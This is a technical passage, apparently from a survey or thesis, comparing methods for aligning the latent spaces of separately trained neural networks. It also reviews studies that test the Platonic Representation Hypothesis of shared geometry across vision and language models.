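Real stretches between the latent spaces are also likely. Lähner and Moeller trained with Adam, apparently without weight decay, and Adam alone removed only part of the stretching in the linear autoencoders of Shi and colleagues.

The number of pairs affects the linear map most. Suppose the best possible linear map misses the target embeddings by independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. If the source embeddings are Gaussian, fitting the map by least squares on $n$ pairs in $d$ dimensions adds, on average,

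$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}$$

to the squared error per coordinate on new inputs. With 60,000 pairs in 50 dimensions, the addition is less than 0.1% of $\sigma^2$. With 100 pairs it is about as large as $\sigma^2$ itself, and as $n$ comes down towards $d$ it grows without limit.

The linear map could still win with few pairs because the noise was low. When Lähner and Moeller cut the number of pairs to 100 in 50 dimensions, its reconstruction error rose only from 0.485 to 0.500. Two runs of one autoencoder on the same images retain much the same information, so $\sigma^2$ is small and least squares has little noise to magnify. Pretrained encoders with different architectures and training data retain different information, and no linear map can recover what one of them discarded, so their $\sigma^2$ is probably much larger. With one pair per dimension, least squares then overfits badly, so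 its poor accuracy is weak evidence against a linear relation.

Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) report a clear case of overfitting in *Latent Functional Maps*. They fitted maps between the 300-dimensional FastText and Word2Vec embeddings, then searched for each of 18,000 words among the translated embeddings. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for different numbers of pairs.

| Method | 50 pairs | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
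|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative representations | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Orthogonal | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Linear | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Affine | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The linear map's performance collapses at 300 pairs, where the number of pairs equals the number of dimensions and the map can fit every pair exactly, including the noise. The affine map is more general, but its performance does not collapse, probably because gradient descent stops before it fits the noise.

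Orthogonal maps also need many pairs. With only 50, the matrix $X^\top Y$ has rank at most 50, so the map on the other 250 dimensions is chosen arbitrarily, which adds noise to every translated word. Relative representations don't use those dimensions, which may be why they do better with few pairs.

A penalty on the size of the linear map would make for a fairer comparison. Ridge regression uses

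$$W_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ limits the magnification of noise. As $\lambda$ grows, $W_\lambda$ approaches a multiple of $X^\top Y$, the matrix from which Procrustes alignment takes its rotation. Both studies fitted their linear maps without such a penalty.

When there are fewer pairs than dimensions, Lähner and Moeller choose the smallest matrix that fits, which also limits the damage. When they used only the average embeddings of the ten digits as pairs, the rigid map did not always do better than the linear one. Its error was lower in 50 dimensions (0.660 against 0.747) but higher in 30 dimensions (0.730 against 0.659).

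### Inverse relative projection

Direct translation needs both networks' embeddings at the same time. In 2024, Maiorca and colleagues proposed inverse relative projection, which removes this requirement by using a relative representation as an intermediate step. The method computes an embedding's similarities to the first network's anchors, then uses the second network's anchors to convert those similarities into an embedding that the second network's existing decoder can use.

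Let $A_X$ and $A_Y$ be the two networks' matrices of centred, unit-length anchors. The pseudoinverse of $A_Y$ turns the relative representation $A_X x$ of a unit embedding $x$ into the translation

$$\hat y = A_Y^+\,A_X\,x.$$

The last step restores the second network's typical embedding length and average embedding. If the networks differ by an orthogonal map $Q$, then $A_Y = A_X Q^\top$ and $A_Y^+ = QA_X^+$. The translation is therefore $QA_X^+A_Xx$, which equals $Qx$ as long as the anchors span the embeddings.

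A stretch makes the method fail in an unexpected way. Leave out the scaling to unit length, and suppose that the second network's embeddings are $Vx$ for an invertible matrix $V$. If the anchors span the space, the same calculation gives

$$\hat y = (V^{-1})^\top x.$$

If $V$ is a rotation, $(V^{-1})^\top$ equals $V$. But if $V$ doubles the first axis, inverse relative projection halves it, so the first coordinate ends up a quarter of its correct size. The method is therefore more sensitive to stretches than Procrustes alignment, which would not rescale the axis.

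To limit noise, Maiorca and colleagues drew several pruned sets of anchors and averaged the resulting translations. They tested the method on every combination of five image encoders or four language models.

| Dataset | Encoder's own classifier | After translation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, broad labels | 0.88 | 0.72 |
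| CIFAR-100, fine labels | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| TREC | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| N24News (news articles) | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Direct translation with an orthogonal map had lost 0.05 on the fine labels of CIFAR-100, compared with 0.20 here, though the encoders and classifiers differed slightly.

They also translated sentence embeddings from Spanish, French and Japanese models into the space of an English one. The translated embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the English model's own embeddings of the same sentences. But different English sentences already have an average similarity of 0.93 in that model, so translating every sentence to the average English embedding would score about $\sqrt{0.93}$, or 0.96. The classification results are much better evidence that the method works.

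### Combining several similarity functions

If different networks are related by different kinds of map, no single similarity function will suit them all. In *From Bricks to Bridges*, Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2024) computed relative representations with four functions: cosine similarity, Euclidean distance, Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute coordinate differences) and Chebyshev distance (the largest absolute coordinate difference).

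They first compared autoencoders trained from five seeds. The function that made the runs most similar changed with the architecture and the dataset. They present this as evidence against the assumption that latent spaces from different seeds differ mainly by angle-preserving maps.

They then combined the functions by passing each of the four lists through its own small trained layer and giving the decoder the sum of the outputs. The table shows accuracy after swapping encoders without further training. The first three columns are averages for one encoder, and the last is for a single pair.

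| Similarity function | ALBERT (a language model), TREC | Graph network, Cora | A vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | RexNet with a transformer's classifier, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Euclidean | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Manhattan | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Chebyshev | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| All four | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The combination usually matches or beats the best single function, without anyone having to know in advance which one that is. The exception is the last column, where cosine similarity alone did better. The Cora result is the most impressive because swapping no longer reduces accuracy. Concatenating the four sets of similarities reached 0.75 on Cora, so most of that gain does not depend on the trained layers.

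For that pair, Cannistraci and colleagues also tried an attention layer that learns how much weight to give each function. It scored 0.17 at first, 0.75 after they tuned its weights on the swapped network, and 0.52 when they tuned the classifier instead. The four lists evidently contained enough information for a good result, but a swap that needs this tuning is not zero-shot.

In hundreds of dimensions, rotations usually change the Manhattan distance little, which helps explain its success on text. The Manhattan length of a typical vector is then nearly proportional to its Euclidean length, which rotations preserve. The change can be larger in low dimensions. For example, turning the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees raises its Manhattan length from 1 to 1.41. The Manhattan distance also gives less weight to large coordinates than the Euclidean distance does, which may help with language models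 in which a few coordinates dominate. The Chebyshev distance depends on a single coordinate, so its poor results are unsurprising.

General stretches can change the values of all four functions, but not of the whitened inner product that Svendsen and colleagues later proposed. Cannistraci and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a formula for each similarity function, and suggest learning the functions instead. They also found that a well-chosen subset could do as well as all four.

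### Aligning functions on a neighbour graph

Latent functional maps can handle nonlinear relations between latent spaces. They are based on a technique for matching three-dimensional shapes that compares functions defined on the shapes instead of the shapes' points.

A function here assigns a number to every input, such as the input's distance from a particular anchor. If a map $T$ matches the points of one space with those of another, it turns a function $f$ on the first space into the function $f \circ T^{-1}$ on the second. This operation is linear in $f$ even if $T$ is nonlinear, because converting the sum of two functions gives the same result as converting each and adding them. A matrix can therefore describe how functions on the two spaces correspond, even when no matrix can do so for the embeddings.

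Fumero and colleagues build the matrix as follows.

1. Embed a few thousand inputs with each network, and connect each input to its 300 nearest neighbours to form a graph.
2. Compute the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that measures how much a function varies between neighbours. Its first 50 eigenvectors are the functions that vary most smoothly, like the low notes of a vibrating surface.
3. For each anchor, take the function that gives every input's distance from it, and describe this function by 50 coefficients, one for each eigenvector.
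4. Find the 50 × 50 matrix $C$ that best carries the first network's coefficients to the second's, with penalties that make $C$ respect the structure of both graphs.
5. Use $C$ to match the remaining inputs in the two graphs, then fit an ordinary orthogonal map to all the matches.

With five anchors, this procedure gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.99 between FastText and Word2Vec, slightly better than an orthogonal map fitted directly with 300 anchors. With two anchors, it failed completely. Both graphs contained the same 2,000 words. The procedure was not given the matches between them, but every word was guaranteed to have a match, which would not be true of two separately collected samples.

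Images of birds were harder. With five anchors, the functional map's mean reciprocal rank was only 0.05. With 50 it was 0.24, compared with 0.06 for the direct fit, and with 250 the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.33. When Fumero and colleagues swapped classifiers among four image encoders, the functional map likewise helped most below about 50 anchors. It is thus mainly useful when few pairs are available. The final translation is still orthogonal, so these results give no evidence that the spaces differ by anything more complicated than an orthogonal transformation.

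The matrix $C$ also provides a measure of similarity, because it is orthogonal when the map between the two surfaces preserves distances. In one test, the team shifted the embeddings of a single class while keeping it separable from the others. CKA fell as the shift grew, but the new measure stayed high. The team counts this as an advantage, since a classifier could still separate the classes. It is a disadvantage when testing whether angles match, because moving one class changes its angles with all the others.

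### Distances along the data surface

Cosine similarity depends on the coordinates of the latent space, which are partly arbitrary because of gauge freedom. Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, replace it with a distance that depends on the decoder's outputs. They assume that networks trained on similar data represent the same curved surface in different coordinates, and measure the distance between two inputs along that surface.

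To measure a path between two embeddings, divide it into $N$ small steps $\gamma_0, \dots, \gamma_N$, decode every point, and add up the changes in the output:

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \|D(\gamma_j) - D(\gamma_{j-1})\|.$$

Suppose one network has a one-dimensional latent space and the decoder $D(z) = 3z$, while another has embeddings twice as large and the decoder $D'(z') = 1.5z'$. The embeddings 1 and 2 in the first network become 2 and 4 in the second, but the distance between their decoded outputs is 3 in both.

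The shortest such path is called a geodesic. Finding it is slow, so Yu and colleagues use the straight line between the two embeddings. On 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the lengths of these lines ranked the pairs almost exactly as the geodesics did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.99. But using straight lines narrows the guarantee. The measured length stays the same under an affine map that the decoder undoes, because affine maps carry straight lines to straight lines. It can change under a map that bends the space.

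Yu and colleagues needed only a few anchors to match test images almost perfectly between autoencoders trained from different seeds. With five anchors, they matched 10,000 images, fitted a linear map to the matches, and obtained stitched reconstructions close to the originals. This is useful in practice but reveals little about latent geometry. If both autoencoders reconstruct their inputs well, the length of a single-step path nearly equals the distance between the original images, whatever the latent spaces look like. The length of a path with more steps does depend on what each decoder produces between the endpoints.

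Pretrained image encoders have no decoder, so the team trained one for each, in two versions. The first is a classifier, and distances are measured by the changes in its logits. The second learns to tell every training image apart. The table shows averages over pairs of encoders, including ResNet-50, two vision transformers and DINOv2, which was trained without labels.

| Measure and similarity | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds | House numbers |
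|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, cosine | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Retrieval, classifier distance | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval, individual-image distance | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Stitching, cosine | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Stitching, classifier distance | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Stitching, individual-image distance | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

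On CIFAR-10, the classifier distance gives the best accuracy after stitching and the worst retrieval (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.05). It preserves little except the class, which is enough for stitching on this dataset. The individual-image distance greatly improves retrieval, but cosine similarity remains best for stitching on ImageNet. The new distances also benefit from extra training on shared labels or images, which pushes the decoders towards similar outputs. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the new decoders and not from geometry the encoders already shared.

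Yu and colleagues warn that straight lines approximate geodesics poorly where the surface curves sharply, typically far from the training data. Smaller steps could help there, but they would require more decoding, and the method already has to decode every step towards every anchor.

### Limits of the fitted maps

All these methods assume that the two networks have learned about some of the same things. Maiorca calls this the basic constraint in his thesis. He expects alignment to fail for models trained on unrelated domains, but notes that no experiment in the thesis tests this. He also accepts Smith and colleagues' finding that successful stitching does not prove similarity, and warns that the risk of wrongly inferring it is greatest when someone trains directly for accuracy after the swap.

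Maiorca notes that inverse relative projection scores 3 to 20 percentage points below the encoders' own classifiers. Latent functional maps are sensitive to the number of eigenvectors, and there is no known way to choose that number without extensive trials. In the word experiment, results were good only with more than 25 eigenvectors. The maps also assume that everything in one space has a counterpart in the other, so they cannot yet align two networks whose representations only partly overlap. Maiorca expects that computing the eigenvectors will require a lot of computation for the largest models.

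Maiorca's thesis describes the link between shared meaning and shared geometry as an observation without a formal theory. It lists what such a theory would have to provide, including a bound on the alignment error in terms of the shape of the data and conditions under which training leads separate networks to the same geometry. Such conditions have been proved for linear networks and a few other simple models, but not for the pretrained encoders in these experiments.

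## Measurements of shared geometry across large pretrained models

Shared geometry can be tested by embedding the same inputs with two trained models and comparing the geometries. This is more direct than swapping parts or fitting maps, which both require joining the models, so that the result depends partly on the decoder or the map. Since 2024, four research groups have made this comparison for vision and language models. They used many of the same models, and often the same 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, but each reached a different conclusion about what the models have in common.

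### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that capable networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even if they differ in training objective, data and modality (the type of input, such as images or text). The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, pictures and captions are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either will recover that world's structure.

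"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using neighbour overlap with $k = 10$. Models that did well on more of 19 image classification tasks also agreed more with one another. Many of the 78 had trained on synthetic images, so unusual training data, rather than weakness itself, may explain some of the disagreement among weak models.

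A vision model and a language model can't take the same input, so for the second test the team gave the vision models the Wikipedia pictures and the language models their captions. Neighbour overlap measures how often pictures that are close together in the vision model have captions that are close together in the language model. The team compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher overlap with the vision models.

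The highest overlap was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

Their theoretical argument predicts much more than shared neighbours. It concerns contrastive learners that distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. For an ideal learner of this kind, the inner product of two embeddings is

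$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability of the two observations occurring together and $c$ is a constant. Suppose every event in the world has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so an ideal vision model and an ideal language model have the same inner products up to a constant. Centring removes the constant, which leaves the two models with the same distances and angles.

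Real captions omit most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect such gaps to limit how closely representations from two modalities can match. In a preliminary test, longer captions increased the overlap.

The theory predicts that all inner products should match, but the experiments compare only near neighbours. The team had first tried CKA and found a very weak trend, even among models of one modality. They considered CKA too strict, since the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

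### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a large model can get a higher score than a small one by chance alone. One reason is width. If you shuffle the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, the average CKA between the two models is not zero but

$$\frac{\sqrt{d_A\,d_B}}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the models' effective dimensions. (The effective dimension counts the directions in which embeddings vary, giving less weight to those in which they vary little.) With 1,024 pairs and an effective dimension of 100 in both models, the chance level is about 0.10. For neighbour overlap it is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 here, however wide the models are.

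The other reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and the highest score tends to rise with the number of pairs, even if all the scores are noise.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs many times and repeat the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, the calibrated score is

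$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

Across 204 pairs of a vision and a language model, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for a score based on Procrustes alignment, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. A version of CKA that depends only on very close pairs of inputs showed no agreement after calibration, so the models matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

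Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that capable models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They say it refines rather than refutes the Platonic hypothesis, because models with the same full geometry would also have the same neighbours. They also note that they look for evidence of convergence and do not prove or disprove it.

Shared architecture can also give models similar geometry. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Wide random networks have similar angles between their embeddings because they average over many units. A high CKA between two language models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same thing. Architecture alone is less likely to explain similar geometry between picture and caption embeddings, because random weights contain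 no information about which caption describes which picture.

### Larger collections of pictures

Among only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, so two models can agree on them just because there is nothing closer to choose. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) by adding more candidates while keeping $k$ at 10. The overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million.

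With more candidates, each model finds better neighbours, but the vision and language models find different ones. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of same-modality models, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the drop is not an inevitable effect of having more candidates.

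When Koepke and colleagues instead set the number of neighbours, $k$, to 1% of the collection's size, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the two modalities share coarse structure, such as broad categories, but organise the details differently. The original test used 10 neighbours out of 1,024, also about 1%, so in their view it measured only coarse structure.

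They also found that newer language models do not continue the 2024 trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The old trend line predicted these models' overlap with DINOv2 worse than guessing the average overlap would have. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. All these comparisons kept the vision side fixed, so better vision models might still raise the overlap.

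A further experiment compared angles more directly. Google's Gemini model wrote captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. For each pair of models, the team computed the cosine distances between all pairs of photographs, or between their captions in a language model, and took the rank correlation of the two lists. Between vision models, this correlation was about 0.95 within a family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. Correlations between vision and language models were only 51–58% as high as those between vision models. With CKA, the figure was 83–92%, because CKA depends mostly on a few dominant directions. Agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words.

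However, these results separate coarse from fine structure less cleanly than the conclusion suggests. Within single ImageNet classes, where only fine differences remain, vision and language models were 77–85% as similar to each other as vision models were to one another. For the average embedding of each class, which contains only coarse structure, the correlation was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 between the least similar vision models. The loss of shared neighbours in large collections is better evidence that fine structure differs.

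### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Aristotelian argument changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, using the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

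After the same calibration, tree overlap also rose with model size. Across the 204 pairs of models, the rank correlation between tree overlap and neighbour overlap was 0.968. You et al. conclude that relations converge at both scales but distances converge much less.

To test distances, they gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_A - \log \tilde d_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

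where $\tilde d_A$ and $\tilde d_B$ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and $\tau$ now sets how strict the comparison is. The table shows how much of the unweighted agreement remained.

| Strictness | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbours | Tree links |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 1$ | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

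The last row requires agreement to within about 1%, so its low value doesn't mean that agreement collapsed. The first two rows are roughly what we would expect if the distances between shared neighbours typically differed by 10 to 20%. For unit-length embeddings 60 degrees apart, a 15% increase in distance widens the angle to about 70 degrees. That is a real mismatch, but far from a complete lack of agreement. You and colleagues emphasized the trend more, which flattened as the comparison became stricter. Agreement also weakened when they compared cosine similarities instead of distances.

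The case for global convergence is weaker than the tree overlap suggests. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because it must connect every input and that link is the shortest available. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. Tree overlap is therefore mostly nearest-neighbour overlap, which explains the correlation of 0.968. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this part of the overlap grows with model size.

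### Ordering the measures by strength

Shi and colleagues argue that the four groups disagree largely because their measures require different amounts of agreement. The table lists the main measures from strongest to weakest. An exact match in one row guarantees a match in every row below it, but not in the rows above.

| What two models must agree on | Measure that depends on it |
|---|---|
| All distances | Direct comparison of distances |
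| All distances, up to one overall scale | CKA |
| The order of all distances | Rank correlation of distances |
| Each input's ranking of the others | Neighbour overlap at every $k$ |
| Each input's $k$ nearest neighbours | Neighbour overlap at one $k$ |

The order of all distances determines the spanning tree, but the rankings of distances from each input do not. The tree does not determine the neighbours.

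Relative representations belong in the top row. For embeddings of length 1,

$$\|x-y\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(x,y),$$

so two models agree on all distances exactly when they agree on all angles. The theory of Huh and colleagues also predicts a match in the top row, while their evidence comes from the bottom one.

Two models can have the same ordering of angles between inputs but different relative representations. Suppose model A places three inputs on a circle at 0, 20 and 60 degrees, and model B places them at 0, 40 and 90 degrees. The angles between them are 20, 40 and 60 degrees in A and 40, 50 and 90 degrees in B. The order of the three pairs by angle is the same, so both models have the same nearest neighbours, rankings and spanning tree. But if the second and third inputs are the anchors, the relative representation of the first is (0.94, 0.50) in A and (0.77, 0) in B.

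Shi and colleagues tested whether pretrained vision and language models share only the order of their distances. If so, one could replace each similarity with its rank among the anchors, as would work for two learners with different contrastive losses. They predicted one model's squared distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with any increasing curve. The curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch. Most of the remaining mismatch was disagreement about the order itself, which using ranks cannot remove.

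The ordering holds strictly only for exact matches. In practice, two wide networks can have a high CKA score even if their embeddings are unrelated and their neighbour overlap is at chance.

### How the number of inputs changes neighbour overlap

Shi and colleagues also varied the collection size from 256 to 16,384 images from COCO, a set of captioned photographs. With $k$ fixed at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew. The rate of decline depended on the kind of model pair.

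| Pair | Change in overlap when the number of images doubles |
|---|---|
| Vision model and language model | −33% |
| Two vision models | −14% |
| Two Pythia-410M language models that differ only in seed | −1% |
| Unrelated embeddings | −50% |

An image's tenth-nearest neighbour is usually much further away in a collection of 256 images than in one of 16,384. Two models share a neighbour only if it is among the ten nearest in both. In a larger collection the ten nearest are closer, so smaller disagreements about distance are enough to change which images are among them, and the comparison tests a finer scale. When the team kept $k$, the number of neighbours compared, at a fixed share of the collection, the scores hardly depended on whether $k$ was 10 or 100.

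They conclude that this change of scale causes at least part of the collapse in *Back into Plato's Cave*. This doesn't contradict the paper's main conclusion. Koepke and colleagues had also described their larger collections as a finer test, and the Pythia models show that agreement can persist under that test. Overlap figures from different papers are comparable only if $k$ is a similar share of the collection.

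The flat result for Pythia is good evidence that models from different seeds agree on fine neighbourhoods, but it doesn't prove that their angles match. Shi and colleagues conjecture that as a collection grows, the overlap should rise towards 1 if two models have the same local shape, and level off below 1 if one is a smoothly stretched version of the other. Their test could not tell these cases apart, and it classified an artificial example of the first case as flat.

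### How a correction can reverse a trend

The Aristotelian hypothesis depends on the finding that CKA loses its trend after calibration, but Shi and colleagues showed that the calibration itself can remove the trend. The chance level of CKA is highest in the layers with the largest effective dimension, so searching for the best layers in shuffled data tends to pick those layers, even if the real agreement is highest elsewhere.

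Suppose a small language model's highest CKA with a vision model is 0.40 and its threshold is 0.10, while a larger language model's values are 0.45 and 0.25. The calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.33, for the small model and (0.45 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.27, for the larger one. Calibration therefore reverses their ranking.

This happened in real models. The table shows the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA, averaged over 17 vision models.

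| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score in the first three families, but more slowly in Pythia. Calibration hardly changed the trend of a version of CKA whose chance level is zero for every pair of layers. When the team compared fixed layers, either middle or final, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. The team therefore regards global convergence as an open question.

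The evidence doesn't establish convergence. It covers only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three sizes would fall into any given order by chance one time in six. Larger models in these families are also deeper and wider, so the effects are hard to separate.

The results also depend on how the embeddings are prepared. The original procedure limits unusually large coordinates before scaling each embedding to length 1. When Shi and colleagues skipped the limiting step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in CKA changed from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. So even the trend that remained after calibration can reverse. This is a particular concern for relative representations because they use plain cosine similarity, which is sensitive to unusually large coordinates.

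Comparing whole networks also avoids having to choose the best layers. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, turn each layer's table of similarities into a random walk among the inputs, then multiply the walks to get one table for the network. They tested this method on benchmarks for similarity measures, but did not use it to test whether networks converge.

### Consequences for relative representations

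Most of this dispute is about whether agreement grows as models improve, but relative representations depend on how closely two particular models agree now. Neighbour overlap between vision and language models could rise with capability and still be far too low to match individual pictures with captions.

Relative representations also require agreement on similarities that shared neighbours don't measure, because most anchors are not an input's neighbours. For example, if a sentence about Bill Gates is an anchor, its similarity to an orange is one of the numbers in the orange's relative representation, even though the exact value may be unimportant to a theory of convergence.

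The measurements suggest that ordinary relative representations should match well enough between vision and language models to identify an item's broad category, but often not the item itself. Vectors that describe how a model's internal state affects its output may match better. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that these vectors approximately agree up to a rotation.

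The evidence for shared geometry is much more favourable within one modality. Vision models order the angles between embeddings of photographs in largely the same way, and language models trained from different seeds continue to share neighbours as the collection grows. But a rank correlation of 0.82 or 0.95 measures only the order of the angles, so their values still need a direct check before anyone relies on them.

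## Translation between modalities with few or no paired examples

A picture and its caption often have related neighbours in their separate latent spaces. Using this similarity requires knowing how one space maps onto the other, which is usually learned from captioned pictures. CLIP, which embeds images and text in one space, learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. If separately trained models already share much of their geometry, far fewer pairs should be enough.

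### How many pairs fix a rotation

Suppose a vision model and a language model have whitened $k$-dimensional embeddings that differ only by an orthogonal map $Q$. We cannot find $Q$ from the averages and covariances of unpaired picture and caption embeddings, however many we have. Both averages are zero, and applying $Q$ leaves the covariance unchanged because $QIQ^\top = I$. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun prove this and show that $k$ pairs are enough to determine $Q$ if their embeddings span the space.

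If two orthogonal maps send the same $k$ independent vectors to the same partners, they agree on every linear combination of those vectors, and therefore on the whole space. With $k-1$ independent pairs, two candidate maps remain, which are mirror images of each other.

More paired examples help when the relation between the two embedding spaces is only approximately a rotation. Balestriero and LeCun fitted a map between a 384-dimensional text encoder and the vision model DINOv2, then used it to search for the captions of 1,000 photographs. The right caption ranked first for 24.6% of the photographs when they fitted the map on about 1,000 pairs, and for 34.6% when they used about 30,000.

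### When a rotation should be enough

Balestriero and LeCun also describe a kind of training that would make two modalities differ by exactly a rotation. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give similar embeddings to two views of the same thing, such as two captions of one photograph. An encoder could satisfy this by giving every input the same embedding, so the objective has to rule that out. One way is to require whitened embeddings. If $z$ and $z'$ are the scenes behind the two views, training then minimises

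$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(z)-h(z')\|^2 = 2k - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[h(z)\cdot h(z')],$$

subject to $\mathbb{E}[h]=0$ and $\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]=I$.

The best embedding consists of the $k$ leading eigenvectors (after the constant one) of a matrix $K$ that records how often each pair of scenes occurs together, relative to how common each scene is. If the $k$-th eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next, these eigenvectors span a unique space, and any two whitened embeddings built from it differ by an orthogonal map. Whitening rules out the stretching that next-token prediction allows.

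Now suppose that an image encoder and a text encoder train separately, but their training pairs connect the same scenes equally often. Both then face the same problem in different coordinates, so their embeddings differ by a single rotation. If the pairs differ, so that the two matrices are $K_1$ and $K_2$, the root-mean-square error after the best rotation is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{\delta}\,\|K_1-K_2\|,$$

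where $\delta$ is the gap between the $k$-th eigenvalue and the next.

The theorem assumes a finite set of scenes, unlimited data, perfect optimisation, and pictures and captions that each fully determine their scene. Real captions don't contain enough information to do this. Vision models such as DINOv2 also usually train on two crops of one photograph, which share lighting and viewpoint that captions don't reliably mention. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets the assumptions exactly. In practice they replace strict whitening with a penalty that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution, and they have not proved uniqueness for that version.

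Their experiments support the prediction about training pairs. They trained the same small text encoder in three ways on Flickr30k, a set of photographs with five captions each. As before, they fitted the map to DINOv2 on about 1,000 pairs. The encoder that learned from different captions of one photograph found the right caption for 24.6% of the test photographs, compared with 13.3% for the encoder that learned from fragments of one caption and 11.8% for the one trained on next-token prediction. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same photograph at once raised its score only to 13.7%, so most of the gain came from the objective.

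A larger version, with 109 million parameters, had a neighbour overlap of 0.184 with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, compared with 0.154 for the language model Qwen2.5-72B. But an image captioner that used CLIP's vision encoder had written two of the three texts for each training image. In a smaller test without those captions, the overlap fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The comparison with Qwen therefore doesn't show what a text encoder can learn without help from images.

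Balestriero and LeCun also built an image captioner by mapping image embeddings into the text space and decoding the results. They fitted three kinds of map on the same 30,000 Flickr pairs and scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions.

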